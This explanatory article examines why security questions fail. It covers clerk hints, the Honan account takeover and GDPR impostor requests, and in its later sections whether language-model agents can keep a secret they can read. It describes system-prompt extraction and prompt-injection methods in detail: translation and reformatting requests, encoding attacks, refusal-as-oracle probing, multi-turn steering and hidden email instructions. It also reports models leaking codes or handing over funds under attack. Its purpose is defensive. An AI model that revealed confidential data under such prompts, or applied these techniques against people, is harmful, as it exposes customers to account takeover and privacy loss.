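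The attacker also needs to know whose posts they are reading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) tested whether language models could match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. If Dana has discussed her first dog under a pseudonym, an attacker may now be able to link the dog's name to her.

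Neither experiment tested whether the inferred facts would work at a bank, so neither shows how many accounts an attacker could get into this way. Both used models less capable than today's.

### What do the rules forbid?

In 2007, the US Federal Communications Commission restricted phone companies' use of biographical questions, after people had obtained others' phone records by calling the company and posing as the customer. Under the new rules, a company could discuss call records with a caller only if the caller gave a password. It could not use readily available biographical information to prompt for the password or to replace a forgotten one. The regulator's examples of such information included a birth date, a home address, a mother's maiden name and a social security number, or even just its last four digits. If the caller had no password, the company could mail the records to the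 address on file or call the customer back on the number on file.

These rules protected call records. They did not stop banks or shops from asking biographical questions.

In 2017 NIST issued guidance that, according to the GAO, effectively barred federal agencies from using knowledge questions for sensitive services. Two years later, the GAO examined six agencies with large public websites. The IRS had stopped using the questions for Get Transcript, and the General Services Administration had stopped using them for Login.gov, the government's shared login service. Veterans Affairs had replaced them for some people. Social Security and the Postal Service meant to reduce their use but had no specific plans, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs HealthCare.gov, did not intend to stop.

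The agencies' main reasons for keeping the questions were cost and the lack of an alternative that worked for everyone. Some applicants, for example, had no suitable mobile phone. According to FedScoop, the health department argued that the alternatives would make it harder for some people to reach federal services. The GAO's Nick Marinos, who led the review, said in a GAO podcast that breaches had made the questions "ineffective".

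The GAO now lists all its recommendations from that report as implemented, but some of the agencies may still be asking security questions. The GAO had recommended only that three of them, including the one that runs Medicare, make a plan to stop, and it closed each recommendation once the agency had a plan. The Postal Service went further and introduced a replacement for the questions in its mail-preview service.

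NIST's current guidelines, published in 2025, strictly limit security questions but don't ban them completely. The volume on enrolment forbids organisations from using knowledge questions for *identity verification*, which NIST defines as confirming that the applicant is the person the identity evidence belongs to. The authentication volume also forbids services from prompting people to use security questions when they choose a password.

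An organisation may still ask for Dana's birth date and check it against official records to help establish that Dana Whitlock exists and which Dana Whitlock the applicant claims to be. It may also use knowledge questions to look for fraud, and could examine an application more closely after a wrong answer, but it can't count a right answer as proof that the applicant is Dana. The guidelines don't bind a private bank unless it has agreed to follow them.

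No one has a good count of how many private companies still rely on security questions. In 2015, Koskinen called out-of-wallet questions standard in financial services, and in 2019, NIST's David Temoshok told PYMNTS that he still saw knowledge questions in use.

### How much does a right answer still prove?

The IRS figures show that some criminals still lack the information they need to impersonate their targets. The impostors had chosen their targets and come prepared, yet 44% of their attempts failed, mostly at the personal details, before the out-of-wallet questions. A few of these failures may have been due to system errors, but many of the thieves' files must have been incomplete or wrong.

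Exposed data doesn't always reach ordinary criminals either. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax theft. If the purpose was espionage, the data may never have been for sale to someone who wants to empty Dana's bank account. The National Public Data files, by contrast, appeared on a hacking forum where people could download them for free.

Even so, the IRS check was very poor at telling prepared impostors from genuine taxpayers. About 78% of genuine taxpayers passed and so did 56% of the suspicious attempts. The value of passing depends on the ratio between these rates:

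odds that someone who passed is genuine = odds before the check × (0.78 ÷ 0.56)

Genuine applicants are about 1.4 times as likely to pass the check as impostors. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors as well prepared as those who attacked the IRS. Then 702 genuine applicants and 56 impostors would pass, and 198 genuine applicants would be turned away. The check would reduce the share of impostors only from 10% of those who apply to about 7% of those who pass.

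This calculation is rough because the IRS estimated the 78% and could count only the impostors it detected. The check would work much better against a stranger with no file, who would rarely know the social security number.

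## How can the questioning itself give information away?

A stranger with no information about Dana Whitlock can start gathering it by calling the companies she deals with and noting how their agents respond. Even if the agents never state a secret, they act as oracles when their replies differ depending on whether a guess is right. The attacker doesn't have to pass the check, and can hang up as soon as a reply confirms or rules out a guess.

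| What the agent does | Example | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that an account exists | "I can't find a customer with that email address." | Whether Dana is a customer |
| Says which answer was wrong | "The phone number matches, but the pet's name doesn't." | One right answer |
| Gives a hint | "Close, check the year." | The day and month are right |
| Reads out masked digits | "Shall I use the card ending in 4471?" | Four digits that another company may accept as proof |
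| Offers multiple-choice options | "Did you live on Elm Street, Mill Road or Bay Avenue?" | A short list with a real address in it |
| Corrects the caller | "I have you at number 41, not 14." | The answer |
| Changes its tone or its speed | A friendly "Let's try again" after one wrong answer, a quick and curt refusal after another | Which guess was better |

The time a refusal takes can reveal whether someone is a customer, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on the agent's words. If the bank's software compares answers only after it has found a customer's record, a refusal takes longer when the customer exists. A caller who times the responses can detect this even if the agent always says "I couldn't verify those details." Tone can also reveal information, especially when the agent is a person or a language model. If a language model's input shows that the birth date was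 right, the model may write a more encouraging refusal, even if nobody intended that. The software can prevent this by telling the model only that the check failed.

### Clerks who helped callers guess

Human staff leak information in these ways too. In 2019, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested five American phone companies for *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each company. Research assistants then played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. They called customer service and asked to move the number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties a phone number to a handset. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

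One AT&T representative told the caller the month in which the customer had activated the account and last made a payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and said whether the guesses were getting closer. US Mobile representatives read out the full billing address on three calls and parts of the billing or email address on others. They offered these details as hints and said they would authenticate the caller once the caller remembered the rest.

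Lee and colleagues concluded that the staff could see the answers in readable form. A language model with Dana's record in its context also has access to her answers in readable form.

### How much does one reply reveal?

Suppose a bank asks for the day and month of Dana's birth and a four-digit number. With 366 possible dates, counting 29 February, and 10,000 possible numbers, there are 3,660,000 possible pairs. If the agent gives a single pass or fail for the pair, a stranger may have to try all of them.

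If the agent says which item was wrong, an attacker can guess the date and the number separately. Finding the date takes at most 366 guesses and finding the number at most 10,000. The total is at most 10,366, about 350 times fewer than the 3.66 million possible combinations. If each reply says whether each item is correct, the attacker can test a new date and a new number together and needs at most 10,000 attempts. The attacker can also give up on the number and use the date at another company.

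Bits, the unit of entropy, also measure how much a reply gives away. A yes-or-no answer gives away one bit when both answers were equally likely, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one number among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, while thirteen can distinguish only 8,192.

An answer to "Is it above 5000?" gives away almost exactly one bit. An attacker who keeps halving the remaining range will find the number after at most fourteen such answers.

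Guessing an exact number is much slower. If the agent says that the number isn't 4471, it has eliminated one possibility in 10,000, which is worth only 0.00014 bits. A right guess would give the attacker all 13.3 bits, but that happens once in 10,000 tries. Taking both outcomes together:

average per exact guess = (1/10,000 × 13.3) + (9,999/10,000 × 0.00014) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The "above 5000" answer is therefore worth nearly 700 times as much to an attacker as a pass or fail on one exact guess.

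No bank would knowingly answer such a question, but telling a caller "you're getting closer" reveals much the same information. After the AT&T representative had given away the month, at most 31 days remained. A caller who hears only whether each guess is too early or too late can find any one of 31 days within five guesses. "Close, check the year" reveals even more, because it confirms one day and month out of 366, or 8.5 bits of information.

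These figures assume that every date and number is equally likely, which is not true of names or favourite foods.

### Where should the bank count failures?

A limit on failed attempts works well when the agent says only pass or fail. An attacker with five tries at a random four-digit number has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it. Hints undo most of that protection. If the agent reveals whether each guess is too high or too low, five guesses reduce the 10,000 possibilities to about 312. If the bank resets the limit each day, the attacker will have the number on the third day.

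Even without hints, limiting failed attempts per call does little against someone who calls again, so failures have to count against Dana's account. Counting them separately for each channel is not much better, because a bank that allows five failures each through its phone agent, chat agent, website and human staff gives an attacker twenty tries.

A failed question also has to keep counting against a person after the agent moves on to the next one. At the phone companies, callers generally needed to pass only one challenge, even after failing several others on the same call. When one right answer is enough, adding more questions makes the check weaker. Suppose an impostor has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of five unrelated questions correctly. The chance of getting all five right is one in 100,000, but the chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

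The companies' software also did not require callers to pass authentication. On nine calls to two of the companies, representatives moved the number to the new SIM card even though the caller had never authenticated correctly.

A per-account limit does little against a trawling attacker. To detect one, the company also has to count failures by source, such as the email addresses that recurred in the IRS logs.

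An attacker can also use the limit to lock Dana out. If three failures close her account until the next morning, someone who knows her name and phone number can keep it closed by giving three wrong answers a day. If the limit were ten, that person would need only seven more wrong answers a day, and the chance of guessing a random number would more than triple.

The bank could slow attempts down instead, perhaps to one an hour. This limits an attacker to 24 guesses a day, but the attacker can still use up each hour's attempt before Dana does.

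A more promising approach is to disable only the method under attack. After several wrong answers to security questions, the bank could stop accepting security questions, the weakest method, for that account and still let Dana in through the app on her phone. This would not help a customer who has no other method or has just lost their phone.

Locking an account after failed answers can reveal who is a customer. If the agent says "this account is locked" only for real customers, an attacker can find out whether someone banks there by failing the questions on purpose under that person's name. To hide this, the system would have to show the same message for made-up customers after the same number of failures.

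### How four digits opened Mat Honan's accounts

An attacker can also combine small disclosures from several companies. In August 2012, intruders who wanted technology journalist Mat Honan's three-character Twitter name took over his accounts and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Honan (2012) reconstructed the attack in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* with help from one of the intruders, who explained the method after Honan agreed not to press charges.

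1. Honan's Twitter profile linked to his website, which gave his Gmail address. Google's recovery page showed a partly masked backup address, m••••n@me.com. This revealed that he had an Apple account and left little to guess about the address.
2. The public registration record for his website supplied his billing address.
3. Amazon's phone staff let a caller with Honan's name, email and billing address add a new card to his account. On another call, they accepted that card's number as part of the proof of identity and added a new email address. After a password reset through that address, the intruders could see the last four digits of Honan's real card.
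4. Apple's phone staff accepted the billing address and those four digits, and issued a temporary password. The caller had failed to answer Honan's security questions.
5. With access to the Apple mailbox, the intruders reset his Gmail password, and then his Twitter password.

They called Apple at 4:33 in the afternoon. By 5:05 they had taken the Twitter account and started erasing his devices to stop him from getting back in.

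Google and Amazon had each hidden most of the information they held, but Apple accepted the four digits that Amazon showed as proof of identity. A company masking a number can't know what every other company will accept, so Dana's bank can't assume that "the card ending in 4471" is safe to read out just because it never asks for those digits itself.

Amazon's staff made a different mistake when they accepted a card number that the caller had added. Answering a question proves nothing if the caller can create the answer. Seven years later, Lee and colleagues found the same weakness at several phone companies, which asked callers about the latest payment on the account. Anybody could make a payment on someone else's account with a refill card from a shop.

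Apple said its staff had not completely followed its policies. But Honan reports that Apple's support line twice confirmed to him that these details were enough, and that his magazine, *Wired*, repeated the method on another account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple, Amazon Close Holes that Allowed Honan Hack*, Amazon then stopped letting customers change account information by phone, and Apple stopped issuing passwords by phone.

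Another leak occurred when Honan himself called Apple for help. He couldn't answer the security questions, and after about an hour the representative called him "Mr. Herman". The representative had been looking at the wrong account and had told Honan a surname from it.

### Asking for somebody else's file

An impostor may be able to get many facts at once by requesting someone else's personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to respond and should use "all reasonable measures" to verify who is asking, but the law doesn't specify which ones.

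In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested whether a stranger could use this right to steal data. James Pavur sent requests to about 150 organisations in the name of his co-author, Casey Knerr, who had agreed to play the victim. He used a new email address made to look like hers, and started with only her name, her likely email addresses and her phone number. He sent the requests in two batches of 75 and used what he learned from the first to make the second more convincing.

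ITPro's *Researcher exploits GDPR rules to uncover partner's data* (2019) reports that 72% of the organisations replied and 83 had data on Knerr. Of those 83, 24% (about 20) accepted the email address and phone number as proof and handed over the data. About 15% asked for evidence that the researchers thought an attacker could easily steal or forge. About 40% asked for something the simulated attacker couldn't provide, most often a login or a message from the email address on file. About 3% misread the request and deleted her account without further checks.

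Some organisations that refused to hand over data still leaked information. About two thirds of those that replied revealed whether Knerr had used their services, which included online dating.

An education company gave Pavur her full social security number without checking his identity. Several organisations disclosed parts of her credit card number, and together these gave him ten digits, along with the expiry date, the bank and the postal code. A standard card has sixteen digits, which would leave six unknown. Because card numbers follow a public checking rule, any five of those six determine the last one, so only 100,000 possibilities would remain. A security firm also sent him her old passwords that had leaked elsewhere, and they still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at a bank.

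Pavur and Knerr point out that an attacker can also use such data to deceive the customer. Someone who can list Dana's recent purchases and recite part of her card number can call her and pretend to be her bank.

The study had only one victim, whom the attacker knew well, and the researchers did not choose the organisations systematically. *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test with two of the researchers as victims and 55 organisations that held data on them.

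| How the organisation handled requests | Organisations | Gave data to the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Only after an online login | 14 | 0 |
| By hand | 41 | 15 |
| Total | 55 | 15 (27%) |

At every organisation that leaked data, a person handled the request. Thirteen organisations asked for a copy of an identity card, and seven of them accepted an altered scan that the researchers had made using a photo and birth date from social media. The other six asked for further evidence. The researchers also persuaded eight organisations to depart from their normal procedure, for example by saying they had lost access to the email address on file. Three of the fifteen organisations leaked data in other ways, such as by including data about someone with a similar name.

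Four of the five financial firms that Di Martino and colleagues tested gave data to the impostor, whereas Pavur and Knerr had the impression that banks and airlines did better than most. Five firms are too few to settle the matter, and the two studies used different attacks. Eight of the fifteen successes in the Di Martino study depended on altered scans of identity documents, which Pavur never forged.

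*GDPiRated* (2019) describes another such attack, which used false reply addresses in emails and letters. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (Lauradoux, 2022) considers a government as the impostor. A government can forge official documents or use its own copies of genuine ones, so even carefully checking an identity card wouldn't stop it.

None of these studies involved AI agents. But an agent that answers access requests by email would be doing the same job that people did badly in them, and if it accepted an impostor, it would release Dana's whole file rather than one fact. The safest organisations in the Belgian study relied on the login that customers already used, rather than on better judgement of the evidence.

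### "Whom did you email on Tuesday?"

If birth dates and old addresses are easy to find, an agent could ask about something more recent. In *Exploring Capturable Everyday Memory for Autobiographical Authentication*, Das, Hayashi and Hong proposed questions about everyday experiences that a person remembers and a smartphone has recorded. Because the answers keep changing, a stolen list of them would soon be out of date. A personal agent that can read its user's mailbox could easily write such questions.

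Das and colleagues found in three studies that users answered these questions fairly well but made systematic errors, which a statistical model could partly allow for. How well other people answer them depends on how close they are to the user.

Hang (2016), in *Exploiting Autobiographical Memory for Fallback Authentication on Smartphones*, logged the phone use of 19 people for four weeks. Each participant then came to the lab with someone they knew, usually a partner or friend. Both answered multiple-choice questions about the phone owner's activity over the previous day, week or month. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

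| Question about | Owner right | Close contact right |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 93.0% | 64.9% |
| Calls made | 71.9% | 50.9% |
| Apps used | 71.4% | 35.7% |
| Music played | 62.2% | 48.7% |
| Photos taken | 56.9% | 47.1% |
| All questions | 73.7% | 51.3% |

Owners remembered recent events best, correctly answering 87.3% of questions about the previous day but only 62.3% of those about the previous month. Some guessers had an advantage on the question "Whom did you call yesterday?" because the owner had called them.

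A single question of this kind separates owners from friends poorly, and requiring three right answers in a row would not have been enough. If the answers are independent, about 40% of owners would pass at the overall rates (0.737³), as would about 13% of close contacts (0.513³).

Hang and two colleagues improved the questions and tested them again. *Dynamic security questions for fallback authentication on smartphones* reports that three questions from the best categories were enough for 95.5% to 100% accuracy. Questions about app installations and communication were the most promising. Only 11 phone owners completed the second study, so the result needs a larger test.

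Strangers are much worse than friends at answering someone's security questions. *Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (2019) collects accuracy scores from earlier field experiments. On questions about phone calls, owners scored 0.76, attackers who knew them 0.13 and strangers 0.0008. On questions about where the owner had been, the scores were 0.69, 0.28 and 0.038. Friends probably do better on questions about places than on those about calls because they know each other's routines.

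Hints may help owners answer questions about their own lives without helping impostors. Albayram and Khan (2015), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Using Hints for Autobiographical Authentication*, studied 24 users over 30 days and found that hints helped owners with every type of question. The hints made no significant difference to strangers' scores and lowered the scores of people who knew the owner. A reminder of an event may be useful mainly to someone who was there, whereas feedback on a guess, such as "you're getting closer", helps anyone who keeps guessing. But the experiment measured how well people answered, and a hint about Dana's Tuesday can tell a stranger something about her day even if the stranger answers incorrectly.

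The questions can also give information away. Hang's software took the wrong options from the owner's own phone records to make them plausible, so anyone who saw a question saw the names of people the owner had communicated with, even if they chose the wrong answer. One pair of participants joked that the study could destroy relationships, and added, "You are revealing information that you actually want to protect."

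An attacker can also compare questions. If the agent asks twice whom Dana emailed on Tuesday, with different wrong options each time, the name that appears both times is probably the answer. Keeping the same options avoids this, but a new question about Wednesday will still show the attacker more of Dana's contacts.

Leaving out the answer options reduces the leak but doesn't end it. "Whom did you email on Tuesday?" reveals that Dana sent an email that day. "Which clinic did you call on Monday?" reveals far more, because it shows that Dana called a clinic. A bank's agent may have no private history to ask about except Dana's transactions, and a question such as "How much did you spend at the pharmacy last week?" discloses part of what the check is meant to protect.

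An attacker can also add entries to the history that the questions draw on. An attacker who calls Dana knows one number in her record of incoming calls, and one who tricks her into calling back knows an outgoing number too. T-Mobile used to accept the last four digits of one recently dialled number as proof of identity. In January 2020, after reviewing the findings of Lee and colleagues, it told them it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers.

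## Can a language model keep a secret that it can read?

An agent that gives callers no hints can still leak Dana Whitlock's answers if its language model can read them. Suppose her bank puts her whole record in the model's context, including the line "first pet: Biscuit", and adds an instruction never to reveal it. The model will usually comply, but an attacker needs only one request that gets it to reveal the name.

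### Why an instruction is not a lock

A database with access control checks whether a request carries the right credentials. If it doesn't, the database refuses, however cleverly someone has worded the request. A language model has no such step. It writes its reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product over its tokens:

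P(reply) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | s₁ … sₙ, q₁ … qₘ, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here *s* stands for the tokens of the system prompt, *q* for the caller's words and *r* for the reply so far. The bank's instruction and the caller's request enter the formula in the same way, and no term represents who is allowed to know what. The instruction "Never reveal the pet's name" makes "Biscuit" a less likely next word, but something the caller says can make it more likely again.

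Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the input as data, which the database then never runs as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models have no equivalent fix because they "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises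 organisations to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

### What training can and can't do

Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others. In its *instruction hierarchy*, OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, followed by the instructions of the company that built the application, the user's messages, and finally tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a series of filters. The model should keep only the replies that the highest-ranked instructions allow, then narrow them by each lower rank in turn, ignoring any conflicting instruction that would leave no reply. If the bank forbids revealing a PIN and the caller asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the caller's request.

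The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule by using a second model as an attacker. The attacker wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break an instruction, such as one to keep a PIN secret, and revised them after each failure. A short program checked whether each reply had broken the instruction, and training rewarded replies that hadn't. Some tasks involved a password that was not confidential, so GPT-5-Mini could not score well by refusing everything.

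The training raised the rate at which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction from 63.8% to 88.2% when people attacked it and adapted to its replies. It still failed in almost one case in eight, and a database that granted unauthorised requests that often would be considered broken.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. Das, Amini and Wu added a confidentiality instruction to the system prompts of five older models. Their attacks then always failed against GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but they still extracted between 65% and 75% of the system prompts given to Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google.

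### Context, memory and training data

A model can leak a secret from its context, from notes saved in earlier conversations, or from the text used to train it. The bank needs a different remedy for each.

The bank's software puts Dana's record in the context, where it stays until the conversation ends. During that time, an attacker can try to extract it without being the caller. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists several incidents of this kind. In one, researchers found that an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send confidential files to an attacker when the recipient later asked for a summary of the inbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no criminal use of it. A personal agent that reads Dana's mail faces the same danger from anyone who can write to her.

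Some agents also keep a memory of notes that they save after one conversation and load into the context of a later one. Something Dana mentions on Monday can then reach whoever talks to the agent on Friday. A bank can file these notes by customer and load them only after authentication. A personal agent is harder to protect because it has one memory and deals with many people, each of whom may properly know different things. *Loose Lips* (2026), a benchmark of conversational leaks from agents with lasting memory, gives the example of medical data, which an agent may share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. A rule to keep the data secret from everyone would wrongly withhold it from the physician.

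Training data is the hardest of these to control. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce passages from its training text word for word, including people's contact details. Later work by the same group found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found that a strange, repetitive request made ChatGPT print memorised text, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI blocked the request, which closed one way of extracting the text but did not remove it from the model.

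This matters for a bank that trains its agent further on recordings of real calls. If Dana said "Biscuit" in one of them, the name could end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent might then produce it for any caller, even without opening her record. The bank can't restrict the weights to one customer at a time, and it can't delete a single answer from them as it would from a database. It is unclear how often a tuned agent would leak this way, but the bank can avoid the problem by removing security answers and personal details from the recordings before training.

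### Forty-four defences, all broken

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether people could design a system that keeps a secret in its context. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Teams first built defences around either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, with a six-character secret in the system prompt. They could add instructions, a program that edited the model's replies, and a second language model to check them. The organisers rejected defences that spoiled the model's answers to ordinary questions, because a model could otherwise protect the secret by refusing everything, which would make it useless. They accepted 44 of the 72 submissions.

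Other teams then tried to extract the secrets over 137,063 chats and succeeded in 5,461 of them, or 4%. Almost half of the 65 attacking teams never got a secret, but every one of the 44 defences failed at least once.

Both models are long out of date, so the 4% says little about current agents. But the competition shows why a low success rate is not much comfort. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

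chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | If 4% of attempts succeed | If 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 57 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An attacker who might give up after typing 57 messages by hand can easily make a thousand attempts by having software write them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe a public contest in 2024 in which an agent called Freysa guarded a pot of cryptocurrency under an instruction never to transfer it. The first 481 messages, from 195 people, failed, but the 482nd persuaded the agent to hand over $47,000.

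The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers reuse their own messages. The 137,063 chats had only 40,878 different first messages, and the 5,461 successful chats had 1,548. A defence that stops a message once will probably stop it again, so repeating the message raises the attacker's chance of success by less than the formula predicts.

An average can also hide differences between agents. Suppose 8% of attempts succeed against half of all agents and none succeed against the other half. The average is still 4%, but an attacker who makes 17 attempts on a randomly chosen agent has only a 38% chance of success, and further attempts can never raise that chance above 50%.

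Attackers also learn from refusals, and the winning teams adapted their attacks to each defence. They also spread attacks over several messages, for instance by starting with harmless questions. About 15% of the successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the failures. The formula therefore predicts poorly for any particular agent, but it shows how much a bank would miss by testing each attack only once.

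### One code, 363 models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2026, called NEVAN, on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They gave each model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code. The prompt also contained instructions never to reveal the code, whether in prose, in translation or in a game, and not to confirm or deny guesses.

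A human researcher directed the attacker, an AI agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers counted a model as captured if the exact code appeared in any of its replies. The agent then moved on to the remaining models.

The agent extracted the code from 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue. Another 50 did not reveal it, and the remaining 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. Among the models that could be tested, 86% revealed the code.

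Most were captured quickly, 183 of them with a single message asking for a translation or rewording of the instructions. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and captured 59 more. Some 2,700 further conversations, for which the researcher chose targets and suggested new approaches, produced only one more capture.

The models that held out were mostly recent ones from the leading companies. Half of the 50 came from OpenAI.

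| Developer | Examples that held out | Examples that gave up the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 |

This is progress since 2024, when every defence failed. But newer models were not always safer, as three of GPT-5's successors failed where GPT-5 did not. A company that picks a cheaper or older model for its phone line, or lets a supplier pick one, may well get one of the 296.

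The result doesn't mean that 82% of models would read out Dana's birth date. One capture was enough to count, so the study doesn't show how often a model leaks. The secret code was also a random string. Training may make a model more careful with a social security number, or the model may be less careful with a pet's name because it looks harmless. The researchers didn't test this, and their models had no customer records, tools or caller to identify.

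Holding out doesn't prove that a model is safe either. GPT-5-Mini was one of the 50, yet Guo and colleagues found that, before extra training, it followed the higher-ranked instruction only 63.8% of the time under human attack. The two results don't conflict, because those attackers were trying to make it break many kinds of instruction, but a more persistent attacker might have done better in NEVAN too. Most NEVAN attempts were a single message, and the model behind the attacking agent was among those that gave up the code.

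### Refusing a request by its wording

A model that refuses to state its instructions may still reveal them when asked to put them in another format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested this on seven mostly older or smaller models, using 46 system prompts that the models had refused to reveal when asked directly. They asked for the same text in a different format, such as the layout of a configuration file. With one common format, GPT-4.1 mini revealed at least part of the prompt in 96% of cases. The researchers think the models treated the request as a formatting job, which is normally harmless, and did not recognise it as a request for the secret.

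Leaks became less frequent when the researchers had another model rewrite each system prompt to forbid partial disclosure and state that confidentiality overrides any other request. With the same format, leaks fell from 96% to 63% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 61% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 89% to 54% for the small Llama 3 8B. A bank that must put something confidential in a prompt should therefore word the prompt carefully, but the researchers could find out how well the new wording worked only by testing it on each model.

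### A refusal that confirms a guess

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the 50 models that never printed the NEVAN code, still leaked information about it. The researchers gave the model a list of three-character strings and asked it to repeat them. When none of the strings came from the code, it repeated the list in all 20 tries. When the list included the code's first three characters, it refused or left that item out in 8 of 20 tries. In some replies it explained that the item overlapped with something confidential.

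The model had been told not to confirm guesses, but it confirmed one by trying to protect the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved similarly, refusing 10 times out of 20, but it gave no reason. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated the list every time.

An attacker can use the model's refusals to guess the secret in pieces. A code of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, too many to try, but its first three characters have only 238,328. Inconsistent refusals offer little protection because the attacker can ask again. If the model refuses 40% of the time when a guess is right and never when it is wrong, and the tries are independent, ten tries have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of exposing a right guess.

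Zoppi Serpa and colleagues already knew the code and tested only its first three characters, so they did not show that an attacker could recover the whole code this way. Dana's birthday or her pet's name would be much easier to recover, because there are far fewer likely answers.

### Leaks that build up over a conversation

A model can also reveal a secret, such as a medical condition, without naming it. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested agents that each held one person's private records and had a legitimate reason to discuss some of them. One agent worked for a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. It was allowed to discuss the patient's latest visit and current conditions, but not family medical history or mental health. The other arranged job interviews for its owner and was allowed to reveal only the free slots in a calendar.

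A second language model, the attacker, played the insurer or the interviewer. It had up to 100 exchanges to steer the conversation towards a forbidden fact while staying polite and on topic. The researchers used invented records for 20 people in each setting and tested two versions of the attacker, one that planned several steps ahead and one that only reacted to the last reply.

| What the attacker wanted | Conversations that leaked it |
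|---|---|
| Family medical history | 65–75% |
| Mental health condition | 60–70% |
| Other job interviews | 55% |
| Confidential meetings | 35–45% |

An older attack that kept no memory of earlier replies between attempts got the family history in only 15% of cases and nothing from the calendars. The attacker that planned ahead got the family history in 55% of cases when it ran on a small model and 90% when it ran on a large one. The agent itself ran on the same model throughout, Qwen 2.5 32B, which is much weaker than current models. Each test also covered only 20 people, so a single leak changes the rate by five percentage points.

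The mental health results are the most relevant to a bank's agent, because in those tests the researchers also counted facts that the attacker could work out. In one conversation, the hospital's agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant. It never named the diagnosis, but the attacker correctly concluded that the patient had depression. Similarly, if Dana's bank forbids its agent to give out her address, the agent may still mention the branch nearest her home and the day her street was closed.

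The attacker diagnosed conditions in every patient who had none, because it treated general remarks about anxiety or depression as hints. Someone trying to pass a security check would soon find out that such a guess was wrong, but an insurer or employer might act on it.

Conversations in which nobody tried to extract anything finished within two to five exchanges and leaked nothing. Most of the successful attacks took no more than ten to twenty exchanges. An agent that ended the conversation once its job was done, or after perhaps eight exchanges, would have prevented some of the leaks with little inconvenience to honest users. But the attacker could call back and continue with what they had already learned.

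### Can a filter catch the secret on its way out?

If the model can't be relied on to withhold a secret, the bank can have ordinary software check each reply before the caller hears it. This output filter applies its rule whether or not the model follows its instructions, and callers can't persuade it to make an exception.

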